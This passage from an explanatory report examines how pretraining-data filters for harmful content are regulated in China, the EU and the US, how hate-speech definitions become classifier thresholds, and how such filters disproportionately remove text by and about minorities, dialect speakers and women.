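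A company can't delete everything about Chinese politics, because the same standard requires it to test the finished model on questions that the model should answer, including ones about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these test questions. It must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a second list, which covers the 17 political and discrimination risks. The company therefore needs training text about the Communist Party but not text that attacks it, which in practice means filtering by viewpoint as well as by subject.

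### The companion standard for pretraining data

A second standard that took effect on the same day, GB/T 45652-2025, deals only with training data. Its final text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), uses the same 29 risks and the same 5% limit. It gives the pass marks of 96% and 98% more weight by putting them in the main text. In GB/T 45654 they appear, like the keyword library, in an appendix that is only "for reference".

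The standard became stricter during drafting. A 2024 draft, translated in CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025), instructed companies to identify risky content and record what they found, and mentioned filtering as one way to make a model safer. The final version requires them to filter all the data and remove the illegal and unhealthy information, but it drops the draft's binding appendix on keyword libraries.

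China's rules also require companies to build separate keyword libraries and classifiers for each language. Apertus left most of its languages unfiltered. A Chinese developer with an equally multilingual collection would have to build many more tools or drop most of the languages.

Companies that use foreign data must also mix it with a "reasonable proportion" of domestic data in the same batch of training. The standard gives no figure. CSET's translators point out that the Chinese word for "foreign" here includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, so the rule counts as foreign much of the Chinese-language writing that mainland censors do not control.

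The oddest rule requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type, where all text in one language counts as one type. Chinese text can therefore come from at most 100 sources. If each domain name were a source, a developer could use only 100 websites, far too few for pretraining, so companies must be counting whole datasets or suppliers as sources, at least for this rule. If they do the same for the 5% limit, the newspaper in the example above might still be included as part of a larger dataset.

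### Who wrote the standards, and how the state enforces them

Forty-one organisations drafted GB/T 45654. They include state bodies such as the national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, universities such as Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan, and companies that had to obey the rules themselves, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax. None of the organisations exists to represent any of the groups that the discrimination rules protect.

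The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which is not legally binding by itself. But companies need the state's approval to launch a chatbot. The Interim Measures require a safety assessment and registration before release, and 238 services registered in 2024 (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). GB/T 45654 exists partly to support that process. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a Bit Wise explainer based on the 2024 draft, concludes that companies have to meet the standard to get a licence, but that doing so is not enough because regulators also run their own tests. NetEase, which sells compliance services, reports that provincial regulators often expect higher scores than the standard requires.

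The checks on training data are the easiest part to evade. Companies do the sampling themselves, and regulators testing a finished chatbot can't see which websites it learned from. Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argued that a company could train on forbidden text and hide this from the authorities. CSET also doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable while Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so fast.

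There is some evidence that regulators look at data. According to Pan and Xu, the Cyberspace Administration of China reported during a campaign against AI misuse from April to July 2025 that the developer Baichuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict rules for collecting web pages. Most of the reported activity concerned matters other than data. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) reports that the first phase led to the removal of more than 960,000 items of illegal content and action against more than 3,500 AI products, with deepfaked voices and faces among the main targets. A second campaign began on 30 April 2026, and Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reports that it would check whether large models were registered and had working safety reviews.

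Outsiders have had trouble reading the rules. In a survey of Chinese AI standards dated 19 December 2025, CSET (2025) found no public copy of the final GB/T 45652, seven weeks after it took effect. It noted that China's standards body now often delays publication by months.

Alibaba employees objected to the approach before the standards were final. In an April 2024 article quoted by Bit Wise, they asked the government for a "more open attitude" to training data and warned against controlling inputs too tightly. They accepted limits to protect national security, personal information and trade secrets, but wanted the state to handle other risks by restricting what models produce. Lin (2025) made a similar proposal, under the slogan "lenient in, strict out", in *Study on constraints and policy responses for production and circulation*, published in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

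Alibaba had a commercial interest, since good Chinese text is scarce and checking it is expensive. Its argument still has merit, because mistakes in an output filter are much easier to correct. The argument is weaker for the open-weight models that Alibaba itself releases, since their users can leave such a filter out. The article did not challenge political censorship, which would hardly have been possible in public, and national security was the first of its three limits. The final standard kept the controls on input, and Alibaba Cloud is among its drafters.

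### What models learn from censored text

These rules are based on the assumption that removing text from training data changes a model's output. The best early test of that assumption, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021), compared the Chinese-language Wikipedia with its domestic rival, Baidu Baike. China has blocked the Chinese-language Wikipedia completely since 2015. Baidu Baike had 16 million entries by 2019, 16 times as many as the Chinese Wikipedia. Baidu reviews every edit before publication and lets editors of politically sensitive pages cite only government media. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the protests of June 1989, the site returned an error.

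They examined word embeddings, a simpler technology than today's language models. A program reads a large body of text and gives each word a vector, a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity, and is 1 when they point the same way. Yang and Roberts scored each political term *t* against a set *A* of positive words, such as synonyms of "stability", and a set *B* of negative ones, such as synonyms of "chaos":

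*s(t) = average of cos(t, a) over A − average of cos(t, b) over B*

A higher score means the term is associated more with stability than with chaos in the text. Differences between the two encyclopaedias' average scores are given in standard deviations, where 0.5 counts as a medium effect and 0.8 as a large one. Terms for democracy scored 0.50 lower in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia, terms for freedom scored 0.62 lower, and terms for the Communist Party scored 1.05 higher.

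Some results did not fit this pattern. With a general list of positive and negative words, the difference for freedom disappeared, and dissidents came out more favourably in Baidu Baike, probably because the encyclopaedia contains so little about them that their names had no clear associations. Filters carry a similar risk, since deleting both hostile and friendly text about a subject leaves a model ignorant of it rather than opposed to it.

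The differences carried over into a practical task. Yang and Roberts trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same 5,000 or so labelled headlines each time and changing only the embeddings. Overall accuracy hardly changed, with the best program scoring 82.8% with Baidu Baike and 81.6% with Wikipedia. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed that the programs made different mistakes. For example, one headline reported the Taiwanese president's hope that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. Human readers and a program using Wikipedia labelled it positive, but the same program using Baidu Baike labelled it negative.

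Yang and Roberts could not separate censorship from other differences between the encyclopaedias, such as who writes for them. An experiment on a modern model gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) took Llama 2, a Meta model that had seen little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on different kinds of Chinese text. After only 6,400 news articles scripted by the government, the model's answers about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web pages, so the language and subject alone do not explain the result.

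Such text is already common in training data. The same researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open web collection, for long passages shared with government-scripted articles or with an official app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They matched 3.1 million documents (1.64% of the total), about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copies. A follow-up by Messing, one of the researchers, found that newer commercial models complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates than the models in the original study.

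Small languages may be more exposed because they have less other text to dilute official writing. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collected 118 million state media articles, found that such articles make up 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of a language, and found that commercial models described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with tighter media control. This is only a correlation, as is the finding in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) that Western models do worse on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese than in English.

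Censorship can also reach a chatbot by routes other than its training data. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. Asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of them, DeepSeek's 36% and Baidu's 32%, while the American models refused between 0 and 2.8%. If censored text were the whole explanation, the Chinese models should have refused much less often in English. They refused somewhat less often, but the gap between languages was far smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. Companies probably teach most refusals after pretraining or add them with a guardrail. The study is observational, and the researchers do not claim to have proved that regulation is the cause.

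None of these studies compares two models that differ only in whether the developer applied the Chinese standards. Still, filtering by those standards would probably raise the share of official writing in the training data. Mainland websites have already removed most of what the standards forbid, so they should pass the 5% test easily, while an independent newspaper in Taiwan may fail.

### What the EU asks developers to disclose

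In July 2025 the European Commission issued a template for the training-content summaries that the AI Act requires. Most of the template covers where the data came from, including a list of the most heavily used web domains. One field concerns harm, and there developers describe in general terms the measures they took to avoid or remove content that is illegal under EU law. The template's examples are blacklists, keywords and classifiers. Developers do not have to reveal trade secrets.

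The Chinese standards specify what to remove and how much may remain, whereas the EU field covers only the method. A developer can complete it without defining illegal content, naming a protected category, giving a threshold or estimating how much text was removed. The phrase "under EU law" also sets a low minimum for hate speech, because the EU's criminal rules leave out sex, sexuality and disability. Some text that is criminal in one member state may not be covered.

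OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra closely follows the template's examples, but it lists measures that the company "may" use and does not answer the template's question about which measures the developer actually took. OpenAI could answer clearly and briefly, for instance by stating that it compared every image with a database of child abuse material and did not look for illegal hate speech in text.

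The Latvian company Tilde went much further than the template requires when it developed TildeOpen, a model for 34 European languages, with EU funding in 2025 and 2026. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) says that Tilde was legally obliged to block Russian state outlets under EU sanctions, along with sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator, from its training data. That is debatable, because the sanctions ban broadcasting and distributing the outlets' content, and it is unclear whether training a model on an article counts as either.

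They chose the second filter themselves. They used software to sort the Russian-language text into 200 topics, then deleted the topics whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents. They reasoned that because Russian law punishes dissent on these subjects, what remains online is one-sided and includes hatred of gay people. They kept these subjects in other languages, where writers can disagree freely.

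The diagnosis is sound, given what Waight and colleagues found about state media, but deleting a whole topic is a crude remedy because it removes Russian exiles' articles against the war along with the propaganda for it. Russia's censors had already taken most defences of gay people off the Russian web, and Tilde's filter then removed many of the rest. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance. They did not test the model for political bias, so nobody knows whether the filter worked.

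### The American order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, and it does not restrict what private customers buy. The first principle, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", says developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

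The order's only example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, under which it includes concepts such as "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism. This makes the neutrality rule lopsided, since a model that slanted its answers towards religious conservatism would break the general principle without matching the example. The order also contains no test for telling an ideological judgement from an ordinary safety measure.

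That gap matters for pretraining filters even though the order is about answers. Suppose a developer removes web pages that call transgender people mentally ill. The developer may see this as removing hate speech, while an official may see it as building in an ideology. A company can at least learn the government's position on such questions from the Chinese standards, but an American supplier has to guess.

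The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 that relies mainly on disclosure. Suppliers must give agencies an acceptable use policy, a description of the model or its data, help materials for users, and a way to report bad answers. Agencies can also ask about steps in pretraining and later training that affect accuracy, about content moderation, and about tests for political bias. Neither the order nor the guidance requires a supplier to add or delete any particular text, and suppliers generally don't have to share sensitive technical data such as a model's parameters. An agency that asks detailed questions could learn more about a filter than the public can from an EU summary, but the guidance doesn't require the agency to publish the answers.

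## How a written definition becomes a removal decision

A law or policy describes harm in general terms, but a filter must either keep or remove each text. Turning the description into that decision takes a guide for raters, the raters' labels, a classifier and a threshold, and each step loses some of what a court would consider.

Filter builders seldom publish all these steps. The fullest account of the early steps is in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how well Twitter enforced its ban on hateful conduct. The researchers used Twitter's policy to label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, then tested classifiers against those labels.

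### From a policy to a label

Twitter's policy forbade promoting violence against people, or attacking or threatening them, because of race, ethnicity, national origin, caste, sexual orientation, gender, gender identity, religion, age, disability or serious disease. The audit's labelling guide used the categories hate, offensive and neutral. The paper's summary of the guide lists only race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender and sexual orientation as protected. A rater who took that summary literally would have labelled an attack on disabled people as offensive rather than hate, and the offensive category was for rudeness that Twitter allowed.

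Other guides cover more than the law does. Pérez, Luque and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection*, labelled replies to Argentine newspapers' tweets about the pandemic. They note that a call to action is a criterion for hate speech in international law, but usually not for computer scientists who build hate speech datasets. They followed the computer scientists and recorded calls to action separately. Their guide also covered attacks on people for their politics, social class or criminal record, none of which appears in article 20 of the ICCPR.

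Tonneau and colleagues hired 36 trained native speakers, three for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. The raters judged only the text of each tweet, so they had little evidence of the speaker's intent and standing, the audience, or the events of the moment, which are most of the Rabat factors. The speaker matters with slurs, for example, because a gay man may greet a friend with a word that would be abuse from a stranger. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) points out that people in the targeted communities disagree among themselves about such uses.

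Developers can restore some of this context. When Pérez and colleagues gave their classifier the news post as well as the reply, its F1 score for detecting hate speech rose by 4.2 points. A filter that scores each sentence separately cannot use such context, even when it is on the same page.

Each tweet's final label was the one that at least two of its three raters chose. Agreement between raters was moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. The lead author then checked every tweet that any rater had called hateful, so one person made the final decision on the disputed cases.

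Most training data records less than this. Each label in Jigsaw's dataset of Wikipedia comments is a yes or no showing whether most raters chose it, according to the description of the dataset in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. A comment that just over half the raters found toxic therefore gets the same label as one that they all did.

### Who the raters are

Raters often disagree about where offence ends and hatred begins, the same line Canada's Supreme Court had to draw in *Whatcott*. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined the HateXplain dataset, whose raters could label a post hateful, offensive or normal. Of their disagreements, 42.6% were between hateful and offensive, compared with the third expected if disagreements were spread evenly across the three pairs of labels. Raters disagreed about 67.9% of offensive posts and 35.5% of normal ones. The paper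 tried three ways of training a classifier, including one that modelled each rater separately, and none of them fixed the errors at this boundary.

Raters' nationality also affects how they label posts. In 2024 Nayeon Lee and colleagues published the labels that raters in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States gave to 1,580 English-language posts. The labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2% of the posts, and those from the two countries furthest apart differed on 26%. *Seeing Hate Differently* (2025), which builds on this work, notes that American raters agreed more often with British raters than with Singaporean ones.

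Political outlook also affects how people rate posts. When 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts, conservatives and people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to find anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to find posts in African American English toxic. A filter built on such ratings could keep racist posts and delete posts by Black writers.

A clearer definition might not help much. In a survey of more than 4,000 people in 21 countries, national differences over what was offensive persisted whether or not raters were given a definition. Raters' own moral concerns, particularly about care and purity, mattered more than the typical concerns of their country. Even with a few raters from every country, the result would therefore still depend on which people were recruited.

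Some labelling questions invite such differences. Slides from Conversation AI, the Jigsaw effort behind Perspective, show a question about whether a comment is likely to make "you" leave a discussion. Developers now often use language models as raters, but their labels differ too. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) found that models gave different estimates of how much hate there was in Singapore online comments in English, Chinese and Malay.

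### From labels to scores

*Dolma* (2024), the paper on the open text collection of that name, describes the remaining steps for a real pretraining filter. To train a "hate" detector, the builders counted a Jigsaw comment as hate if it had any toxicity label other than obscene, such as insult or threat. A comment that called another editor an idiot could therefore become a training example of hate.

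Different tools can flag very different shares of the same dataset. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found toxic language in 0.01% of C4 documents with a word list, and in 5.75% with a classifier that counted a document as toxic if any one sentence was toxic. C4's builders had already removed documents with a blocklist, so a second word list was bound to find little.

Developers can also skip the labelled examples and put a definition straight into a prompt for a language model. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) broke 20 definitions into 14 elements, such as the target, the likely consequences and a list of protected characteristics, and tested recombinations of them on three fairly small models. On HateCheck, a set of test sentences written to expose mistakes, Mistral's F1 score ranged from 73.9 to 81.7 depending on which elements the definition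 contained. Meta's Llama 3 did best on the same test with no definition, possibly because it had seen the test in training. A carefully written definition can therefore make a filter less accurate if the model applies it badly.

Tonneau and colleagues tested classifiers on ordinary tweets, which is harder because hate speech is rare in them. Averaged across languages, only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. They measured precision, the share of flagged texts that are hateful, and recall, the share of hateful texts that a classifier catches. No threshold for flagging tweets gave both high precision and high recall. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which gives a verdict instead of a score, had high recall but very low precision. Many of the wrongly flagged tweets were rude but didn't attack a protected group.

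The scores were better for ranking. About half of the hateful tweets scored in the top 3.2%. Even so, a filter that deleted that top 3.2% would remove roughly 20 other tweets for each hateful one.

### From scores to deletions

The researchers therefore recommend that people review the highest-scoring tweets. That could work for a social network but hardly for pretraining. Reflection had 97 billion web pages after deleting exact copies. Checking just one page in a thousand, at the 100 items an hour that Tonneau and colleagues assumed for tweets, would take one person more than 500 years. In practice, developers use a score threshold to decide what to delete, and nobody reads the deleted text.

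Dolma's builders compared two thresholds for filtering hate speech. Removing every sentence that scored above 0.4 cut 5.5–7.3% of the text, while a threshold of 0.0004 cut 29.1–34.9%. Small test models generally did better on the more heavily filtered text. The builders still chose 0.4, because the lower threshold would have left them short of their target of two to three trillion tokens. They weighed performance against quantity and didn't use a definition of hate speech to make the choice.

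Most sentences scored close to 0 or 1, so any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 would have had a similar effect, according to the builders. For this filter, the choice of comments to use as examples of hate probably mattered more than the exact threshold.

### Using hateful words and mentioning them

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. The sentence "Snow is cold" uses the word "snow", and "'Snow' has four letters" mentions it. Similarly, someone who writes that Jews are greedy uses a slander, while a historian who traces its origins mentions it.

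A footnote in the Supreme Court's opinion in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* transcribes remarks from a Klan film, including the slogan "Send the Jews back to Israel" and several sentences with a slur for Black people. The judges needed the quotations to explain what Ohio had punished. Because the slur is on the Shutterstock list, C4's rule would delete the whole opinion. Dolma's filter works sentence by sentence, so it might delete the quotations and leave the legal reasoning. A model trained on the result would learn that the speech was protected but not what the speakers had said.

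Classifiers are bad at telling whether a text uses hateful words or only mentions them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested them on hateful statements and on replies written by experts, which often repeated some of the words. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the replies and missed 37% of the hateful statements. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9% and missed 20%. It made fewer mistakes on replies that it had correctly recognised as mentioning the words, and prompts that explained the difference between use and mention reduced errors further.

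Llama 3 did far worse in the tests by Melis and colleagues, misclassifying 94% of one group of sentences that quoted hate speech to condemn it. Telling Mistral that some offensive content is not hate speech cut its errors on misleading but harmless sentences from 35% to 23%, but it then missed 29% of hate speech with altered spelling, up from 21%. Newer and larger models probably do better, but a filter for billions of pages has to use little compute per page, so results for small models remain relevant.

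Quotation may matter less in everyday arguments. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) removed quoted passages from replies that challenged hateful posts and replaced common slurs with "person". The average toxicity scores hardly changed, which suggests that many of the replies were rude in their own words. Court judgments, news reports and history books are more at risk of removal, since the quotations may be the only hateful words in them.

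### Topical and toxic pages

Mendu and colleagues use a version of this distinction in their taxonomy. For each kind of harm, they label pages that discuss it "topical", pages that promote it "toxic" and all others "safe". An encyclopaedia article about riots is topical under hate and violence, while a page that promotes racial hatred or endorses terrorism is toxic.

The team ran a deliberately broad prompt over a million web pages, which left about 50,000 candidates, and then sampled 491 test pages across topics. The two experts who labelled them reached an agreement of 0.77 on a scale similar to the one in the Twitter audit, which is good for such a difficult task. But only 43 pages were toxic for hate and violence, and only 12 for self-harm.

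The team's final prompt for GPT-4 Omni had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79 for toxic pages on test pages from this set. Perspective managed 0.80 and 0.51, partly because it was not built for harms such as drug dealing. When the team ran the prompt over a million pages from each of three web collections, it produced these estimates:

| Collection | Toxic, all harms | Topical, all harms | Toxic, sexual | Toxic, hate and violence | Topical, hate and violence |
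|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

C4 has far fewer toxic sexual pages than Common Crawl but no fewer hateful ones, as expected from a blocklist of mostly sexual terms. It also has about nine topical pages on hate and violence for every toxic one. If a filter deleted both kinds, about nine-tenths of the hate and violence pages it removed would be news, history and criticism.

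HarmFormer, the cheaper classifier that the team trained for use at scale, has trouble with this category. Its precision and recall were 0.88 and 0.81 for all toxic pages, but only 0.59 and 0.44 for hate and violence. It missed more than half of the toxic pages in that category, and 41% of the pages it flagged as toxic for hate and violence were not. Most of these false positives merely reported an incident or somebody's hateful statement.

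Even these figures probably overstate HarmFormer's performance. Its test labels came from the GPT-4 Omni prompt, which itself had trouble with news reports, so the scores measure agreement with another model. The team also left out many safe pages to balance the data. An ordinary web crawl contains many more safe pages, which creates more chances for false positives.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show how much the rarity of harmful text matters. Suppose a collection has one million documents, 10,000 of them harmful, and a filter removes 90% of the harmful ones. Of the million, 20,000 mention one minority group, and 400 of those are harmful. The filter also removes 6% of the harmless documents that mention the group and 2% of the other harmless documents.

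- Among documents that mention the group, it removes 360 harmful and 1,176 harmless ones, or 1,536 in all.
- Among the rest, it removes 8,640 harmful and 19,408 harmless ones, or 28,048 in all.

The filter removes 29,584 documents, and only 30% of them are harmful. It removes 7.7% of the documents that mention the group and 2.9% of the others. Documents that mention the group are harmful twice as often in this example, but that explains little of the gap. If the false positive rate were 2% for both sets of documents, the filter would remove 3.8% of those that mention the group.

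The next table adds invented error rates for a higher, more lenient threshold and a lower, stricter one.

| | Lenient | Original | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents caught | 60% | 90% | 97% |
| False positive rate, documents mentioning the group | 1.5% | 6% | 12% |
| False positive rate, other documents | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| Total removed | 11,146 | 29,584 | 60,572 |
| Share of removed documents that are harmful | 54% | 30% | 16% |
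| Removed, documents mentioning the group | 2.7% | 7.7% | 13.7% |
| Removed, other documents | 1.1% | 2.9% | 5.9% |

Moving from the original setting to the strict one catches another 700 harmful documents and deletes another 30,288 harmless ones, or about 43 for each additional harmful document caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. A developer might accept that loss to remove instructions on making nerve gas but not to remove insults.

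A share of 30% is realistic. *mOSCAR* (2024), which describes a multilingual web collection, reports a manual check of 1,000 English and 1,000 French documents that the collection's filter for unsuitable content had removed. It reports toxic content in 568, which is 28% if that figure covers both languages.

The unequal treatment is easy to miss. In the original setting, the false positive rate for the whole collection is 2.1%, close to the 2% for documents that do not mention the group. The group's share of the collection also falls only slightly, from 2.0% to 1.9%. A developer would have to check the documents that mention the group separately to discover that their false positive rate is 6%.

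## Whose text and whose names are removed

A filter can remove text by members of a group or text about them. These are different sets of pages, since a gay man may blog about bicycles and a straight reporter may cover same-sex marriage. If a filter removes too many pages about a group, the model will learn little about it, and if it removes too many pages by the group's members, the model will be worse at understanding how they write. Mentions of a group are easy to search for, but web pages seldom state who wrote them, so researchers have to guess an author's group from dialect or look for a self-description.

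### The early findings

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) gave the first detailed evidence in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, which examined C4, the Google collection filtered with Shutterstock's word list. They rebuilt C4 with and without the list and found that the list had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%.

To study authorship, they used a program that guesses a document's variety of English. Its makers trained it on 60 million tweets, using census data on race for the places where people posted them. The word list removed 42% of the documents the program classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it classed as White-aligned English.

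Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 sets of words for genders, sexual orientations, races and religions. Words for sexual orientations were the most likely to appear in removed documents. The researchers then read small samples of the removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Some of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating. So for these two words, most of the sampled pages were ones the list was meant to remove. The list did worse on removed text as a whole. When a program sorted 100,000 removed documents by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups, and others dealt with medicine, science, law and politics.

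The dialect figures have since become less certain. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, ran the same program on C4 and found a similar loss, with 37% fewer documents in African American English after the word list than before. They also asked three native speakers trained in linguistics to read 1,054 of the texts the program had picked out. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the program gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those to which it gave a probability above 0.9. Many of the remaining texts were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The 42% is therefore a removal rate for a mixture of real writing and spam, and nobody knows the rate for the real writing alone.

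Grammar gives somewhat firmer evidence. Deas and colleagues used a second program to find constructions such as "he running", without "is", which a list of rappers is less likely to contain. All 17 constructions they counted were less frequent after the word list was applied, and the one without "is" no longer ranked first.

They also tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than White Mainstream English. But they chose texts to which the first program gave a probability of at least 0.8, and their own readers had found the dialect in fewer than a third of C4 texts in that range. Some of the 13 filters may therefore have been rejecting spam. Most of the 16 scored transcripts of ordinary conversation higher than song lyrics or tweets, but few such transcripts are online. The researchers suggest that the choice of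 sources may affect the dialect's share of training text more than filtering does.

### What the losses do to a model

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of making a finished model, GPT-2, less toxic. None was a pretraining filter, although one, further training on only harmless comments, works in a similar way. The paper then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. One of the four methods multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

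To test the effect of dialect, Xu and colleagues used pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in each variety of English, so differences in subject matter can't explain the result. Perplexity rose disproportionately on the African American versions. People who compared the models' continuations of tweets also found that the treated models went off topic more often when the tweet was in African American English. The researchers attributed this to the training labels, since raters unfamiliar with the dialect often mistake it for abuse.

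In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested filtering by training models from scratch on C4 after removing documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 on Perspective, Google's toxicity tool. The filtered models predicted all kinds of text less well, but their predictions worsened most for African American English and for sentences about women and ethnic minorities. An unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, while the filtered models did worse on those about women. Among the ethnic groups, the unfiltered model was best at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering worsened predictions of that text the most.

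This is the most direct evidence that a filter can make a model worse at handling text by and about minorities. But the filters were severe. The strictest removed 78% of C4, whereas the Apertus team removed 5% of documents in each language it filtered, so most real filters probably do less damage. Welbl and colleagues also warn that a small gap in prediction doesn't prove that a model is fair.

### Authors who describe themselves

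In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied authors through their descriptions of themselves instead of guessing from dialect. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where owners often give their occupation or location, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. The filters judged quality or checked that a page was in English, so the results apply to developers' quality filtering, not to their removal of harmful text, which cuts less.

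Occupation made a large difference to which pages were removed. When the researchers used an imitation of GPT-3's quality filter to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, they lost 33% of the pages by home inspectors and 24% of those by estate agents. When they kept only the highest-scoring tenth, they retained 38% of the pages by news correspondents. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations generally scored slightly lower. The filter's examples of good text are Wikipedia articles, books and pages recommended on Reddit, which probably contain more journalism than home maintenance advice.

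One language filter was also 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, partly because many Asian sites mix English with another language. But some expected biases did not appear. The filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, and a country's scores were not significantly related to the size of its economy. Lucy and colleagues add that some owners may be glad that their pages are left out of a model's training.

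*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a May 2026 review, still relies on studies from 2019 to 2024, including those by Dodge's team and Lucy's, to argue that filters exclude communities. Two newer studies have looked at who is mentioned in removed text.

### Seven filters and four groups of people

Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of 55 technical reports found little concern with this question. The developers of ten models, including Claude, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, did not describe any harm filter. The survey singles out Dolma's builders as an exception because they checked how their toxicity filter treated different English dialects.

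Stranisci and Hardmeier then ran an experiment on five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 English documents. They searched for people's names and matched them to a database of 10.8 million people drawn mainly from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. The average sample contained 128,025 mentions, and 79% of these were of men. They sorted people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a label that also covers minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

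They tested two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality classifiers. The table gives the share of mentions that each removed.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list, shortened | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
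| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Quality classifier, Reddit links | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Each of the five harm filters removed a larger share of women's mentions than of men's, and the researchers conclude that harm filters systematically make women less visible in training text. But the effect is tiny. Even the Shutterstock list, the harshest of the five, would lower women's share of all mentions only from 21.5% to 21.2%. With Perspective, the gap between women and men is about four mentions per sample. The quality filters had a much larger effect in the opposite direction, and the one based on Reddit links would raise women's share to 24.7%.

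The removals followed no consistent pattern by origin. The Shutterstock list removed Western people's names more often than post-colonial people's, and the Hatebase list did the reverse.

Pornography probably explains part of the gender gap. Among the Western women whose names the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common for Western women in the full sample. The removed men had much the same occupations as men in general. Some removals were mistakes. One of the five most frequent matches for the Hatebase list was "married to", a phrase common in harmless biographies.

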